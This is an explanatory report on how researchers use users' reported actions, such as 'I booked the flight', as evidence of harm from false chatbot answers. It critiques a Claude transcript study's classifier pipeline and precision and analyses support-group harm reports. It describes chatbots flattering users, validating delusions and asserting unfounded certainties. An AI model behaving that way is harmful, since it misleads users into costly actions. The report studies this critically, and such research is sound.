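# What users say they did: reported actions as evidence of harm from false information given by chatbots

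## From a false answer to a real loss

Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on large language models, which produce text by predicting the words likely to come next. Their answers are fluent but sometimes false. People who receive a false answer sometimes return to the conversation and mention what they have done since, such as "I booked the flight" or "I quit my job". A *reported action* is something a person says they have already done, with no other proof. Researchers who study harm from AI use reported actions as a sign that a false answer had consequences outside the chat. The strength of this evidence depends on what else they can find out about the case.

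In an invented example, a traveller asks a chatbot whether she needs a visa for a two-week holiday abroad. The chatbot wrongly tells her she doesn't. A little later she writes "I booked the flight". On the day of departure the airline checks her documents and refuses to let her board. She loses the fare and the holiday.

To say that the chatbot's answer cost her the holiday is to say five things at once:

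1. The chatbot made a false claim.
2. The traveller believed it.
3. She acted, by booking the flight.
4. She booked because of the claim.
5. A loss followed.

Each of these links can fail while the others hold.

The claim may have been true when she asked, if the country changed its rules a week later. An answer can also contain an error that makes no difference. *Fact checking what matters* (Cunliffe-Jones, 2026) sets out a method for judging which false claims could do damage, and gives the example of a news report that gets the type of aircraft in a crash wrong. Readers still understand the crash correctly. Similarly, if the chatbot had told the traveller to get a visa but misspelt the name of the office that issues it, she would still have known that she needed one.

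She may have booked without believing the answer. Some people buy a flexible ticket first and look up the rules afterwards. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews how researchers measure people's use of AI advice. It treats trust as an attitude and reliance as a behaviour, and points out that a person may have to rely on a system without trusting it much.

She may also have believed the answer but done nothing, because she couldn't get the time off or the money together. Cunliffe-Jones has a separate test for this, which is whether people who believe a false claim also have the capacity and motivation to act on it. Her statement "I booked the flight" may also be untrue. She may have put two seats on hold and called that a booking, or she may be testing how the chatbot responds.

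The chatbot's answer may not be why the traveller booked. She may have been going anyway, for her sister's wedding, for example, or a friend who made the trip last year may have given her the same wrong information. In *(Why) Is Misinformation a Problem?*, a review of work from eleven disciplines, Adams, Osman and colleagues (2023) argue that writers on misinformation tend to take its link to behaviour for granted and mistake a correlation for a cause. In an article for The Conversation, they describe the usual assumption as a chain from misinformation to bad beliefs to bad behaviour, and object that belief and behaviour can each influence the other. A traveller who already wants to go may ask about visas hoping to hear that she doesn't need one, and so believe that answer more readily.

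Finally, the loss may not follow, or it may have another cause. The destination may sell visas on arrival. Or a storm may close the airport on the day of departure, so she would have lost the holiday even with a visa.

Small doubts at each link add up to a large doubt about the whole. Suppose that, across many conversations like hers, each link holds nine times in ten when the earlier ones hold. All five then hold in about 59 per cent of the conversations (0.9⁵). At eight times in ten, the figure is 33 per cent. These numbers are made up, but they show why a story that sounds plausible at every step can still be more likely wrong than right.

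### When the answer is a forecast

A government publishes the answer to the visa question, but much of what people ask chatbots has no such answer. For example, an office worker might describe his plan for a bicycle repair shop and ask whether it will work. The chatbot replies that the business is certain to succeed. Three weeks later he writes "I quit my job". The shop closes after a year.

The chatbot's claim that the shop was certain to succeed was unfounded when the chatbot made it, because nobody could have known that. It would have been just as unfounded if the shop had prospered. The shop's closure doesn't settle whether the claim was false, since sound businesses fail too. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study of conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude, uses the term "false precision" for unwarranted specificity about things that are inherently unknowable.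 To cover such cases, this report uses *false claim* to mean an untrue or unfounded statement by a chatbot about a matter of fact, including agreement with a false belief that the user already held.

That definition doesn't settle every case. If the chatbot had written only that the shop was "a strong idea", it would have given a judgement with hardly any fact to test. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026), a paper on how people choose among AI advisers, similarly says that personal and moral advice may have no single objectively correct answer. It adds that people sometimes accept advice from a system they have reservations about, which makes following advice weaker evidence of believing it.

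It is also hard to tell how much a chatbot changed a user's belief. The office worker brought the idea to the chatbot himself and presumably thought well of it already. Chatbots tend to agree with or flatter their users at the expense of accuracy, which researchers call *sycophancy*. The flattery may have made him more confident in a belief he already held, but a conversation usually doesn't show how much more confident the user became.

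The resignation is easy to confirm because the employer has the letter, but the reason for it is harder to establish. People resign over pay, over a manager, or because they have saved enough, and most of them talk to someone at home first. A sentence from a chatbot is one influence among these. Unlike the traveller's case, which ends on a known day at a particular gate, a resignation also has no obvious date on which to measure the loss. The owner of a new shop may be living on savings in his third month and earning twice his old salary in his fifth year, so whoever judges the case has to choose a date.

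### Why researchers look for actions

A false answer alone shows only a risk of harm, although researchers can check it against the facts more easily than they can interpret a user's actions. *Name it to tame it*, a paper from the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, defines an "AI hazard" as an event in which an AI system could plausibly lead to harm, and an "AI incident" as one in which the system has directly or indirectly led to harm. The visa answer was a hazard as soon as it appeared on the screen, and it became an incident at the airport if one counts a lost fare as harm to property.

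Schwartz and Waters (2026) make a similar complaint in *Real-World AI Evaluation* about tests that report a single "hallucination rate", the share of a model's output that is fluent but false. When evaluators treat such errors as abstract, they overlook whether users notice and correct the error or trust it and pass it on. Two travellers may receive the same false answer, but one replies "are you sure? my airline says otherwise" while the other packs her bags.

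The next piece of evidence is the user's reply, but users can agree politely without believing the answer. Many people write "Thanks, that makes sense" to end a conversation. In *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, a study of how users respond to chatbot answers, Biswas and Lin (2026) label a reply "accepting" when the user carries on without visibly checking or challenging the answer. They add that their labels identify visible acts, not private trust. Even users who sincerely believe an answer may not act on it. In *What do we study when we study misinformation?*, a review of experiments on false information, Murphy and colleagues (2023) advise researchers who have measured only beliefs not to draw conclusions about behaviour.

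An action is a further step from a false answer towards a real loss. Booking a flight costs money and leaving a job costs a salary, so people are less likely to do either because of a claim they think is false. Actions also leave records, such as a booking reference or a resignation letter, that someone else can sometimes check. For these reasons, Sharma and colleagues accept "I booked the flight" as evidence that a user has come to believe a false claim, provided the conversation also meets their other requirements.

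All statements of this kind call for caution, because a user can type "I booked the flight" as easily as "thanks", without having paid for a flight.

### Plans, reports and documents

The strength of a statement as evidence of an action depends partly on its tense. "I'm going to book tonight" describes a *planned action*, something a person says they will do. People often don't carry out their plans, and the traveller may change her mind after seeing the fares. "I booked the flight" describes a *reported action*. It becomes a *documented action* when something other than her word confirms it, such as a receipt, a court filing, a laboratory result or a system log. The airline's confirmation email would confirm the booking, as would the transaction log if the chatbot had booked the flight itself through the airline's website.

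A document such as a receipt shows that the booking happened and usually when. If it is timed an hour before the traveller asked the chatbot about visas, the chatbot's answer did not cause the booking. But a receipt timed after the answer does not show why she booked.

*Reliance* means acting because one believed a claim, not merely after hearing it. Experimenters often use the word more loosely. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes two of their usual measures. "Switch fraction" is how often people drop their own first answer and adopt the AI's. "Weight of advice" is how far they shift towards the AI's answer on a continuous scale. Someone who first estimates 100, sees the AI propose 200 and settles on 150 has moved half of the way. Both measures are useful records of movement towards the advice, but a person can move without being convinced.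 Agreement alone is even weaker evidence of reliance. Raees and Papangelis point out that one cannot tell how the AI's advice influenced a decision just because the two match. For example, a traveller who agrees with a chatbot that she doesn't need a visa may already have believed that before she asked.

*Attribution* is the judgement that a particular conversation caused a particular action. It requires comparing what the person did with the *counterfactual*, which is what they would have done had the chatbot not made the false claim. Nobody can observe the counterfactual for an individual traveller, and it depends on what we imagine the chatbot doing instead. She would have applied for a visa if it had answered correctly, but if it had given no answer, she might have searched the web and found the same mistake on a travel forum.

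The *base rate* is how often an action or condition occurs in the population anyway. Suppose that two in every hundred employees resign in a given month. Of ten thousand employees who discuss their work with a chatbot that month, about two hundred would resign even if the chatbot had no effect on anyone. If all of them wrote "I quit my job" in the chat, the two hundred messages would look alarming but would only reflect the base rate.

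*Precision* is the share of flagged cases that are real cases. If a researcher's software flags a hundred conversations and fifty-nine are real cases, its precision is 59 per cent. The figure means little unless the reader knows what the researcher counted as a real case. Software may be very good at finding conversations where a user reports making a booking after a false answer, but much worse at finding those where the false answer caused a loss. Precision also doesn't measure how many real cases the software missed.

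### Actions without harm, and harm without actions

Even when a user acts because of a chatbot's false answer, it takes separate evidence to show that the action left the user or anyone else worse off. Suppose the traveller believed the false answer and booked because of it. If her ticket is refundable and she discovers the mistake in time, she has lost only twenty minutes. The office worker could act on an unfounded claim and end up better off, either because the bicycle shop thrives or because it fails and leads him to a better job.

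Harm can also occur with no action at all. For example, a man might describe a mole on his arm to a chatbot, read that it is certainly cancer, and spend ten sleepless nights before a routine appointment he had already booked, where the doctor finds nothing wrong. He was harmed by the distress and lost sleep, although he did nothing because of the reply. Researchers disagree about whether to count cases like his. Cunliffe-Jones requires an "objectively verifiable" injury to someone's interests, and holds that neither a false understanding nor a fleeting emotional response qualifies. He does allow that a falsehood can sometimes injure without anyone acting on a belief in it, for instance by damaging the mental health of a vulnerable person.

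Sharma and colleagues, by contrast, consider a person already worse off, or "disempowered", to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, whatever they go on to do. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) allows for both views by separating harm in the process of manipulation from harm in its outcome. The choice between them greatly affects how many cases of harm are counted. Under Sharma and colleagues' framework, the traveller was harmed when she believed the answer. Cunliffe-Jones's framework would count the harm only once she reached the gate, and would count none for a traveller with a refundable ticket.

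### Things people did not do

Some of the worst outcomes come from inaction. Suppose a woman with chest pain asks a chatbot whether she should worry, reads that she has probably strained a muscle, and stays at home. If she is having a heart attack, the false answer may do her serious harm. But people rarely write "I didn't go to the doctor" to a chatbot, because from their point of view nothing has happened, and someone who becomes seriously ill may never return to the conversation. A search for phrases like "I booked" or "I quit" will therefore miss cases like hers.

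The law of deceit treats action and inaction alike. The Oregon Supreme Court (1976), quoting a standard textbook, describes reliance on a false statement as reliance "in taking action or refraining from it". Inaction is harder to prove. A receipt confirms a purchase, but the absence of a doctor's appointment is evidence only if the user would otherwise have made one, so an investigator has to establish what the user would have done before there is any event to explain. Usually the best an investigator can hope for is a trace of the original intention, such as an appointment that the user cancelled an hour after the conversation.

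The traveller's case also contains an omission. She couldn't board the plane because she never applied for a visa, which "I booked the flight" does not mention. If she was flying to her sister's wedding, she would have booked the ticket whatever the chatbot answered, so the false claim did not cause the booking. But with a correct answer she would also have applied for the visa, and she would have been at the wedding.

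## Finding reported actions in chat transcripts

A chat transcript can contain both the chatbot's false claim and the user's account of what they did next, so transcripts are the obvious place to look for reported actions. But statements like "I quit my job" are so rare that finding a few would mean reading thousands of conversations, most of them private. Sharma and colleagues, who presented *Who's in Charge?* at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, used language models to read conversations instead. They estimated that 0.048 per cent of conversations with Claude, or about one in 2,100, show a user who has adopted a false belief or acted on one.

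This figure does not measure the rate at which people act on false information from a chatbot. The reasons are how the search handled the conversations and what instructions the models received.

### From 1.5 million conversations to 720

Sharma and colleagues drew a random sample of 1,499,397 conversations from consumer traffic on Claude.ai between 12 and 19 December 2025. To protect users' privacy, nobody read the conversations. The researchers used Clio, an Anthropic tool in which language models label and summarise conversations so that staff see only the labels and summaries.

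A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, first screened the whole sample. It removed conversations that looked like plain tool use, such as debugging code, and those in which the user had malicious aims. It kept 110,233 conversations, about 7 per cent of the sample.

A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated each remaining conversation as "none", "mild", "moderate" or "severe" on several scales. The most relevant scale here is *reality distortion potential*, Anthropic's term for a conversation that could lead a user into false beliefs. In an example of "moderate" that Sharma and colleagues gave the model, a user hears clicking sounds and thinks a neighbour is spying through the television, and the chatbot replies that this is "absolutely possible". A chatbot that spends forty messages supporting a user's belief that her husband is poisoning her counts as severe. A separate scale, *action distortion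 potential*, covers users who hand personal decisions to the chatbot, for instance by having it write their messages to a partner.

These ratings describe what a conversation could do to a user. Opus 4.5 then checked the conversations with moderate or severe potential for text showing that the user had adopted a false belief or acted on it. Anthropic calls such cases *actualized reality distortion*. About 7,200 conversations had moderate or severe reality distortion potential. The published rate of actualized distortion, 0.048 per cent, corresponds to about 720 conversations, or one in ten of those.

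### What earns a "Yes"

For each conversation, Opus 4.5 had to answer "Yes", "No" or "Unknown". Its instructions list seven kinds of evidence, any one of which is enough for a "Yes". The first is a user's statement that they took a specific action because of the distortion, for example "I booked the flight", "I quit my job" or "I told my doctor".

The other six kinds of evidence concern what the user believes or feels. A user can say that a false belief has grown stronger, that they have changed their mind about a fact, that their whole understanding of reality has shifted, or that they feel foolish for having believed the chatbot. They can also state an interpretation as confirmed fact ("Someone heard me") or thank the chatbot for confirming a delusion. A user who writes "I'm convinced now" about a conspiracy theory therefore gets a "Yes" without reporting any action, so 0.048 per cent is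 not a rate of reported actions. Sharma and colleagues don't break down the flagged conversations by type of evidence, so reported actions could make up most of the 720 or only a small part.

The instructions are otherwise strict. They exclude planned actions, such as "I'm going to book tonight", and discussions of what the user should do. They also exclude role-play, fiction and users who knowingly deceive somebody else, such as a student who hands in an essay that Claude wrote. A user who finds a tarot reading meaningful without taking it as a literal prediction doesn't count either. The model should treat "That makes sense" as ordinary politeness and answer "Unknown" whenever it is in doubt.

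The belief must also be false or unfounded. If the chatbot confirmed a suspicion that was correct, Sharma and colleagues don't regard the user's sense of reality as distorted, however strongly the user now feels about it. This requirement makes sense, but a model that sees only the transcript often can't check whether it is met. For example, Opus 4.5 can recognise that 5G masts don't cause COVID, but it can't find out whether a particular user's husband is abusive.

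Cases of this kind are common in the sample. Sharma and colleagues found that the potential distortions were most often about another person's thoughts and feelings. In one group of conversations, users describe conflicts with a spouse, and Claude declares the spouse's behaviour "textbook abuse" after hearing only one side. Suppose a woman in such a conversation writes "I moved out on Sunday". Claude's certainty was unfounded, but if her husband really was violent, moving out may have been a good decision.

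A user who writes "I told my doctor" about a chatbot's false diagnosis has acted on it, so the conversation qualifies. But the visit may be how the user learns that the diagnosis was wrong, so the phrase is poor evidence of harm, even though it is good evidence that the user took the diagnosis seriously.

### Regret as a condition

Sharma and colleagues wrote different instructions for *actualized action distortion*, in which a chatbot's influence leads a user to do something that doesn't reflect their own values or judgement. The model can answer "Yes" only if there is evidence that the user took a specific action because of the chatbot and that they expressed regret, resentment or some recognition that the action wasn't really their own choice.

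The user also has to state the causal connection between the chatbot and the action. "I sent the email you wrote and it backfired" is enough, but "I made a terrible decision last week" is not, because it doesn't mention the chatbot. An action that the user took before the conversation can't count. The instructions for false beliefs are looser. They require judging whether the belief is related to the conversation and whether any action was based on the distortion, but the user doesn't have to blame the chatbot.

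The same message can therefore count under one set of instructions and not under the other.

| What the user writes | Actualized reality distortion | Actualized action distortion |
|---|---|---|
| "I'm going to quit my job" | Doesn't count | Doesn't count |
| "I'm convinced now" | Counts if the belief is false or unfounded | Doesn't count |
| "I quit my job" | Counts if the user acted on a false or unfounded belief | Doesn't count without regret and a link to the chatbot |
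| "I followed your advice and quit, and it wasn't what I wanted" | Counts only if a false or unfounded belief lay behind it | Counts |

Counting a reported action as harm only if the user expresses regret has two advantages. A user who writes "you made me do stupid things" has at least considered why they acted, and is unlikely to be making polite conversation. The requirement also avoids labelling people as harmed when they are content with what they did.

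But regret depends heavily on how things turn out. Two people may each send a former partner a message written entirely by Claude. One gets a warm reply and is delighted, while the other gets blocked and writes "I regretted it instantly". Both handed over the same decision in the same way, but only the second can appear in the count. Sharma and colleagues tell the model to leave out choices that a user made freely and that merely ended badly, yet a short message like "I wish I hadn't sent it" can mean either that the words weren't the user's own or that the reply was unkind.

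Users also need time to see the result of an action and regret it. The researchers looked at each conversation in isolation, so they could see this regret only if the user returned to the same conversation to express it. Someone who sends a message at midnight may do so by morning, but a user who resigns to open a shop may take a year to regret it and is unlikely to look up the old chat.

These conditions help explain why the second rate is so low. Opus 4.5 found actualized action distortion in 0.018 per cent of conversations (95 per cent confidence interval 0.016 to 0.021). That is about 270 conversations, compared with roughly 13,200 that had moderate or severe action distortion potential. In the summaries of that larger group, users often confirm that they used Claude's text, saying, for example, "I sent it". These are reported actions too, but they don't count unless the user regrets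 them. Not every conversation in the 0.018 per cent involves an action outside the chat, because users who regret relying on Claude so much also count.

Regret would be a much worse test for false beliefs, because people who never discover that a belief was false have no reason to regret acting on it. Sharma and colleagues found that most users in their main group of actualized cases expressed continued belief. If they had also required regret for this group, they would have excluded the users most convinced by the false claims.

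### What the flagged conversations contain

The most detailed description of these users is a summary that a language model wrote of "approximately 50 instances". The users had come to believe that dead people were alive and stalking them, that the police or intelligence agencies were watching them, that a romantic interest had hidden feelings for them, or that they had uncovered a vast property fraud. The summary lists actions they appeared to take:

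- cancelling subscriptions
- writing documents
- sending confrontational messages
- ending relationships
- preparing public announcements

Elsewhere, Sharma and colleagues write that some users confronted the supposed conspirators or moved away. The consequences in the summary include lost money, damaged relationships, legal trouble, isolation and health effects.

This shows that a search of transcripts can find serious reported actions, but it is weak evidence of how common they are. The summary doesn't give the number of users who did each thing, and cancelling a subscription is much less serious than moving house. The matching summary of regretted messages also gives a figure of about fifty, as does an unrelated summary about ghostwritten news articles. The figure may reflect how many conversations the summarising model received at a time, rather than how many there were in total.

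The wording also needs some caution because the quotations in these summaries are illustrative, not verbatim, to protect privacy. Sharma and colleagues also noticed during development that the summaries weren't always faithful to the conversations. One phrase given as a sign of belief is "this makes so much sense", but under the instructions, "That makes sense" is mere engagement and should not count. Those users may have written something stronger alongside it, or the model may have applied the rule loosely.

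In its account of the study, Anthropic says there was "reasonable evidence (but not confirmation)" that people had acted. That phrase fairly describes a reported action.

The flagged conversations cluster in a few subjects. According to Anthropic, the rate of actualized cases of any kind was about 0.65 per cent in conversations about society and culture, 0.57 per cent for relationships and lifestyle, and 0.34 per cent for health. It was below about 0.1 per cent in every other subject, including software development, the largest. The rate was also higher among users who treated Claude as an authority or had become attached to it. These users may well be easier to mislead, but they may also be easier to detect, because someone who calls a chatbot "Master" probably tells it more about their life and states their beliefs more openly than someone who sends only brief replies.

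### Ratings and the rise in 2025

Claude's users can click a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button, which shares the conversation with Anthropic. Sharma and colleagues applied the same instructions to 563,612 rated conversations from October 2024 to November 2025. Users gave 79.8 per cent of them a thumbs-up. The thumbs-up rate was higher than this for conversations with actualized reality distortion and substantially lower for those with actualized action distortion.

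The high ratings fit the finding that most of these users went on believing the false information. They also mean that a company looking for harm only in complaints would miss many of the people its chatbot had misled. But some of the contrast in ratings comes from the definitions. A conversation normally needs an expression of regret to count as actualized action distortion, so low ratings are unsurprising, as Sharma and colleagues acknowledge. For false beliefs, several of the example phrases express gratitude, such as "thanks for opening my eyes", so the search will tend to find satisfied users.

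Among rated conversations, actualized reality distortion began to rise around June 2025, reached about 1 per cent by August, and then partly declined. The August figure isn't comparable with the rate in the December sample, which is about a twentieth as high, because people choose which conversations to rate and are more likely to rate one that struck them as very good or very bad.

That choice also makes the trend hard to explain. Signs of distortion in general increased around the time Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, but they rose over several months, and a new model alone would more likely have caused a sudden jump. Conversations about risky subjects became more common, but the rates also rose within those subjects. Users may have become more willing to discuss private troubles. Or, as Claude made fewer simple mistakes, users may have had less reason to rate ordinary conversations,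 so troubling ones made up a larger share of those rated. Sharma and colleagues don't claim to know which explanation is correct.

### How many of the 720 are real?

Opus 4.5 will have flagged some conversations wrongly. The precision of the search depends on the model's *sensitivity*, which is the share of real cases that it flags, and its *false-positive rate*, which is the share of other conversations that it flags.

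Neither number is known for the actualization check, but an illustration with invented values shows how much they matter. Suppose that the model checked 7,200 conversations, flagged 720, and has a sensitivity of 80 per cent. Suppose also that its false-positive rate is 5 per cent. If *N* is the number of real cases, the flagged conversations consist of 80 per cent of *N* plus 5 per cent of the rest:

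0.8*N* + 0.05(7,200 − *N*) = 720

This gives *N* = 480. The model found 384 of those and flagged another 336 conversations by mistake, so its precision is 384 out of 720, or 53 per cent. With a false-positive rate of 1 per cent, the precision would be 91 per cent.

| Assumed false-positive rate | Real cases among the 7,200 | Real cases flagged | Flagged by mistake | Precision | Real cases as a share of the whole sample |
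|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 820 | 656 | 64 | 91% | 0.055% |
| 2% | 738 | 591 | 129 | 82% | 0.049% |
| 5% | 480 | 384 | 336 | 53% | 0.032% |
| 8% | 200 | 160 | 560 | 22% | 0.013% |

If the model wrongly flagged 10 per cent of ordinary conversations, its mistakes alone could produce all 720 flags without a single real case. Even among the 7,200 suspicious conversations, most users give no sign of having been misled, so a small error rate can still produce many false flags.

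Sharma and colleagues report a confidence interval of 0.045 to 0.052 per cent for the 0.048 per cent figure. The interval shows only how much the figure might have varied with a different sample of 1.5 million conversations, and is calculated as if the model had labelled every conversation correctly. Changing the false-positive rate from 1 per cent to 5 per cent moves the estimate by several times the interval's full width.

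### How the researchers checked the model

Sharma and colleagues tested the main severity ratings against those of one human labeller, who rated 50 English-language conversations on seven scales. Opus 4.5's ratings exactly matched 74 per cent of the 350 human ratings and were within one level of 96 per cent.

Only conversations rated moderate or severe go on to the actualization check, so what matters most for that check is whether the model and the human agree on which conversations are at least moderate. The second figure doesn't show this. If the human chose "mild" and the model chose "moderate", the two were within one level of each other, but the conversation was wrongly sent to the check. About 22 per cent of the ratings were off by exactly one level. By Anthropic's figures, conversations with mild reality distortion potential were more than three times as common as those with moderate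 or severe potential, so even occasional overrating would add many to the 7,200.

The test of the actualization check was much smaller. Sharma and colleagues adjusted the instructions until the model's answers matched their own judgement on "a handful of positive examples", which they had found among rated conversations. This shows that the model can recognise those cases, but not how it performs on new ones, because the researchers tuned the instructions on the same examples. Positive examples alone also can't show how often the model wrongly flags a conversation.

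To fill this gap, Sharma and colleagues argue that actualized cases are so rare that a model prone to false positives would have produced many spurious detections when they ran it over the larger set of conversations from which the examples came. The reasoning is sound, but they don't report how many conversations the model scanned, how many it flagged or how many of those flags were wrong, and readers need those numbers to judge how strong the argument is.

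Another of their results casts some doubt on the argument. They wrote instructions for detecting *actualized value judgment distortion*, in which a user adopts a moral view from the chatbot and later disowns it. When they developed these instructions, they couldn't find any positive examples among the rated conversations. But their later analysis of ratings includes an approval rate for conversations that the model had flagged as containing this distortion. Those could be real cases that turned up in a larger search, or false detections of the kind that, according to the argument, would have been noticed.

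Reviewers could settle much of this by reading a hundred of the flagged conversations, chosen at random. That would let them estimate the precision to within about ten percentage points, enough to tell 53 per cent from 91. They can't read the December sample for privacy reasons, but users who click a rating button agree to share their conversation. In August 2025 alone, the model flagged 1 per cent of a sample of 42,857 rated conversations, or roughly 430. The precision might differ somewhat in ordinary traffic, but an estimate from rated conversations would be a far better guide than a handful of examples.

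Other researchers who study private conversations face the same difficulty. *Human-AI Collaboration at Scale* (2026) covers 250,000 conversations, but its researchers had no access to the raw Claude.ai text and refined their categories on WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. One of their published examples shows how much interpretation even a simple label can require. A user describes "refining a foolproof method for reality shifting" and asks for help choosing a destination. Reality shifting is an online practice whose followers try to move their awareness into another world, and some believe they succeed. In the researchers' label, the conversation is private fictional brainstorming with no meaningful consequences. That may well be right, since the user goes on to specify a quest as if designing a game. But a reader who took "foolproof method" literally would see a false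 belief. Under Sharma and colleagues' instructions, the first reading leads to "No" and the second could lead to "Yes", and a reader can't tell from the opening message which one is correct.

### Lower bound or upper bound

Sharma and colleagues say, with good reason, that their rates are likely a lower bound on how often users come to harm of this kind. People may act on what they read and never mention it. They may not realise that anything went wrong, or they may realise it months later and see no point in telling a chatbot. If the woman with chest pain stays at home, the transcript will not show that she did or what happened to her. The screening model also misses some cases. In a test on 5,000 conversations, it dropped about 12 per cent of those that Opus 4.5 rated as having moderate or severe potential for some kind of distortion.

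These reasons all concern cases that the search misses. False positives raise the figure by an amount that depends on the precision. In the illustration above, the two kinds of error cancel out at a false-positive rate of about 2.2 per cent. If the rate is lower, missed cases outnumber false positives and 0.048 per cent is too low even as a measure of what the 7,200 transcripts show, while a higher rate makes it too high.

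*How People Use ChatGPT* (2026), a study of conversations from India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, also used a language model to sort conversations, but it describes its figure for one category as a "noisy upper bound". The category, "Expressing", was meant for users who are mainly sharing something personal. When the researchers labelled 194 conversations by hand, they found that the model had put too many in this category. Many of the misplaced conversations came from users who had mentioned their feelings while asking for information or help with a task.

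The two descriptions differ partly because they concern different errors. *How People Use ChatGPT* asked how many transcripts fit a category, and its hand labels showed that the model had put too many in it. Sharma and colleagues were thinking of everyone a chatbot had misled, including people who never wrote about it. Such cases may be far more common than one conversation in 2,100. But the argument for this rests on what transcripts leave out, so it would hold equally well if the model had flagged 200 conversations or 2,000.

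Multiplying the published rate by the precision gives a lower bound based on the transcripts themselves. This is about 0.044 per cent of conversations if the precision is 91 per cent, and about 0.026 per cent if it is 53 per cent. Sharma and colleagues use the example of a chatbot that has a hundred million conversations a day. At that volume, even the lower rate would mean about 26,000 conversations a day in which a user visibly takes on a false belief or acts on it.

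### Would the search find the traveller?

A search that counts "I booked the flight" as evidence should find the traveller who asked about a visa, but it could easily miss her.

Her conversation first has to get past the screening model, Haiku 4.5, which was instructed to drop "information lookup" and other plain factual questions, such as hers about visa rules. It was also instructed to keep conversations in which the chatbot makes up information, and to keep anything doubtful, but to apply these instructions it would have to detect that the visa answer was wrong. If Haiku 4.5 makes the same mistake about the rules as the model that answered her, it will treat the conversation as an ordinary, successful exchange and drop it.

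If the conversation is kept, it is checked for reported actions only if Opus 4.5 rates its potential as at least moderate. The instructions class fabricated information as severe, which might be enough. But they class a failure to correct minor factual errors as mild, and exclude what they call task failures, such as wrong calculations. A single mistake counts for more in domains classed as high-stakes, which include medical treatment, legal jeopardy and financial decisions worth over $10,000 or a fifth of the user's assets. A two-week holiday probably falls short of that. If Opus 4.5 rated her conversation as mild, "I booked the flight" would not be counted as evidence.

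The office worker with the bicycle shop is more likely to meet the test. The instructions exclude bad advice on subjective matters, such as career choices, so the conversation would probably have been excluded if Claude had only called the shop "a strong idea". But Claude told him that it was certain to succeed, and the instructions treat confident claims about an unknowable future as distortions of fact. One of their examples of a severe case is a user who plans, with the chatbot's encouragement, to invest his life savings according to the phases of the moon. If the office worker then writes "I quit my job" in the same conversation, he meets the test.

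The search is therefore better at finding people whose doubtful beliefs a chatbot encouraged than people it gave a wrong fact. Sharma and colleagues conclude that reality distortion comes mostly from chatbots agreeing with what users already think, and that outright fabrication is rare. They may be right, but a screening step that sets aside factual questions would make fabrication look rarer than it is. Their test of the screening model couldn't rule this out, because they compared the model's choices with ratings by Opus 4.5, which might have overlooked the same wrong answers.

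### Running the search elsewhere

The December figures come from one company's chatbot in one week, when Claude Sonnet 4.5 handled 62 per cent of the conversations. Other chatbots behave differently and attract different users. Sharma and colleagues expect the rates to vary substantially between companies, and published their full instructions so that others could compare.

Published reruns of those instructions on other chatbots are hard to find. *From Diagnosis to Inoculation* (2026) instead builds on the study by matching the aims of a teaching programme about AI to the categories of distortion. The match is closest for the three main kinds of distortion and weaker for factors such as emotional attachment. The paper gives no new evidence on how often the distortions occur.

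One obstacle is that the cases are so rare. At a flag rate of 0.048 per cent, a public collection of 100,000 conversations would yield about 48 flags, perhaps half of them mistaken. Researchers can get round this by starting with the chat logs of people already known to have been in trouble, as in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026), but such logs can't show how common the trouble is. The companies hold the large collections, which outsiders rarely see.

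In February 2026, Anthropic began to offer some access through a pilot with outside partners, including METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. The partners write a fixed set of questions, and Claude answers them for each conversation in a sample. With such a tool, outside researchers could ask separately whether the user reports a completed action, whether the action came after the false claim, and whether the user gives the claim as the reason. The answers would separate people who did something from people who only said they were convinced. Claude's answers could be wrong, however, so somebody would have to read a sample of the conversations to check how often they are right.

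## Collections of harm reports, donated chat logs and patient records

Researchers can start with people who already think that a chatbot harmed them, or whose families think so, instead of searching random conversations. These people can describe what happened outside the chat, which a transcript seldom shows. Their accounts mostly concern *delusions*, beliefs that a person holds firmly despite clear evidence against them, rather than wrong answers to practical questions, such as those about visas.

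### 185 reports to a support group

The Human Line Project is a support group for people who feel that a chatbot has harmed them emotionally. Its founder, Etienne Brisson, found early cases by writing to people who had posted about such experiences on Reddit. WAER (2026), an American public radio station, quotes him as saying that in the first week he contacted about 25 people, around ten replied, and six of the replies involved a death or a stay in hospital.

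Between August 2025 and February 2026 the group gathered 237 responses through a form on its website. Researchers at King's College London analysed them for *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues, 2026). They removed duplicates and responses with too little detail, leaving 185 reports. Ninety-five were first-hand and 90 were second-hand, mostly from close relatives and partners. Brisson co-authored the paper, but the London researchers coded and analysed the responses independently.

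Two raters with clinical experience read each report and marked each feature as present, possibly mentioned, not mentioned or explicitly absent. A third rater settled disagreements, and the published figures count only features marked "present". The raters found job loss in 31 reports (16.8 per cent) and relationship breakdown in 61 (33.0 per cent). Financial loss and loss of a home each appeared in 17 reports, and divorce in 11. Morrin and colleagues warn that the lack of any mention of an outcome isn't evidence that it didn't happen, so more than 31 of these people may have lost a job.

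The reports contain less about what the chatbot wrote. In 59 of the 185, the raters found that the chatbot had validated the user's beliefs. They found this in only 50 of the 102 reports that clearly described delusions. Some of the others may involve a different false claim, such as a chatbot's statement that it was conscious. But the figure for job loss covers all 185 reports, including those that don't clearly describe a false claim.

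The raters also disagreed fairly often. Morrin and colleagues measured their agreement with *Cohen's kappa*, which is 0 when two raters agree no more than chance would produce and 1 when they agree completely:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

For financial loss, the raters agreed on 90.3 per cent of reports, but kappa was only 0.55. Most reports don't mention money, so two raters who usually choose "not mentioned" would agree about 78 per cent of the time by chance. The raters improved on that by about 12 percentage points out of a possible 22, which gives the kappa of 0.55. They disagreed on 18 reports, and the final count of financial losses was 17. Some of those disagreements may have been minor, such as between "possibly mentioned" and "not mentioned", but the count clearly depends a good deal on the third rater.

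Kappa was similar for relationship breakdown (0.57) and for whether the chatbot validated the user's beliefs (0.52). It was higher for hospital admission (0.74), which requires less interpretation. Morrin and colleagues don't give a kappa for job loss.

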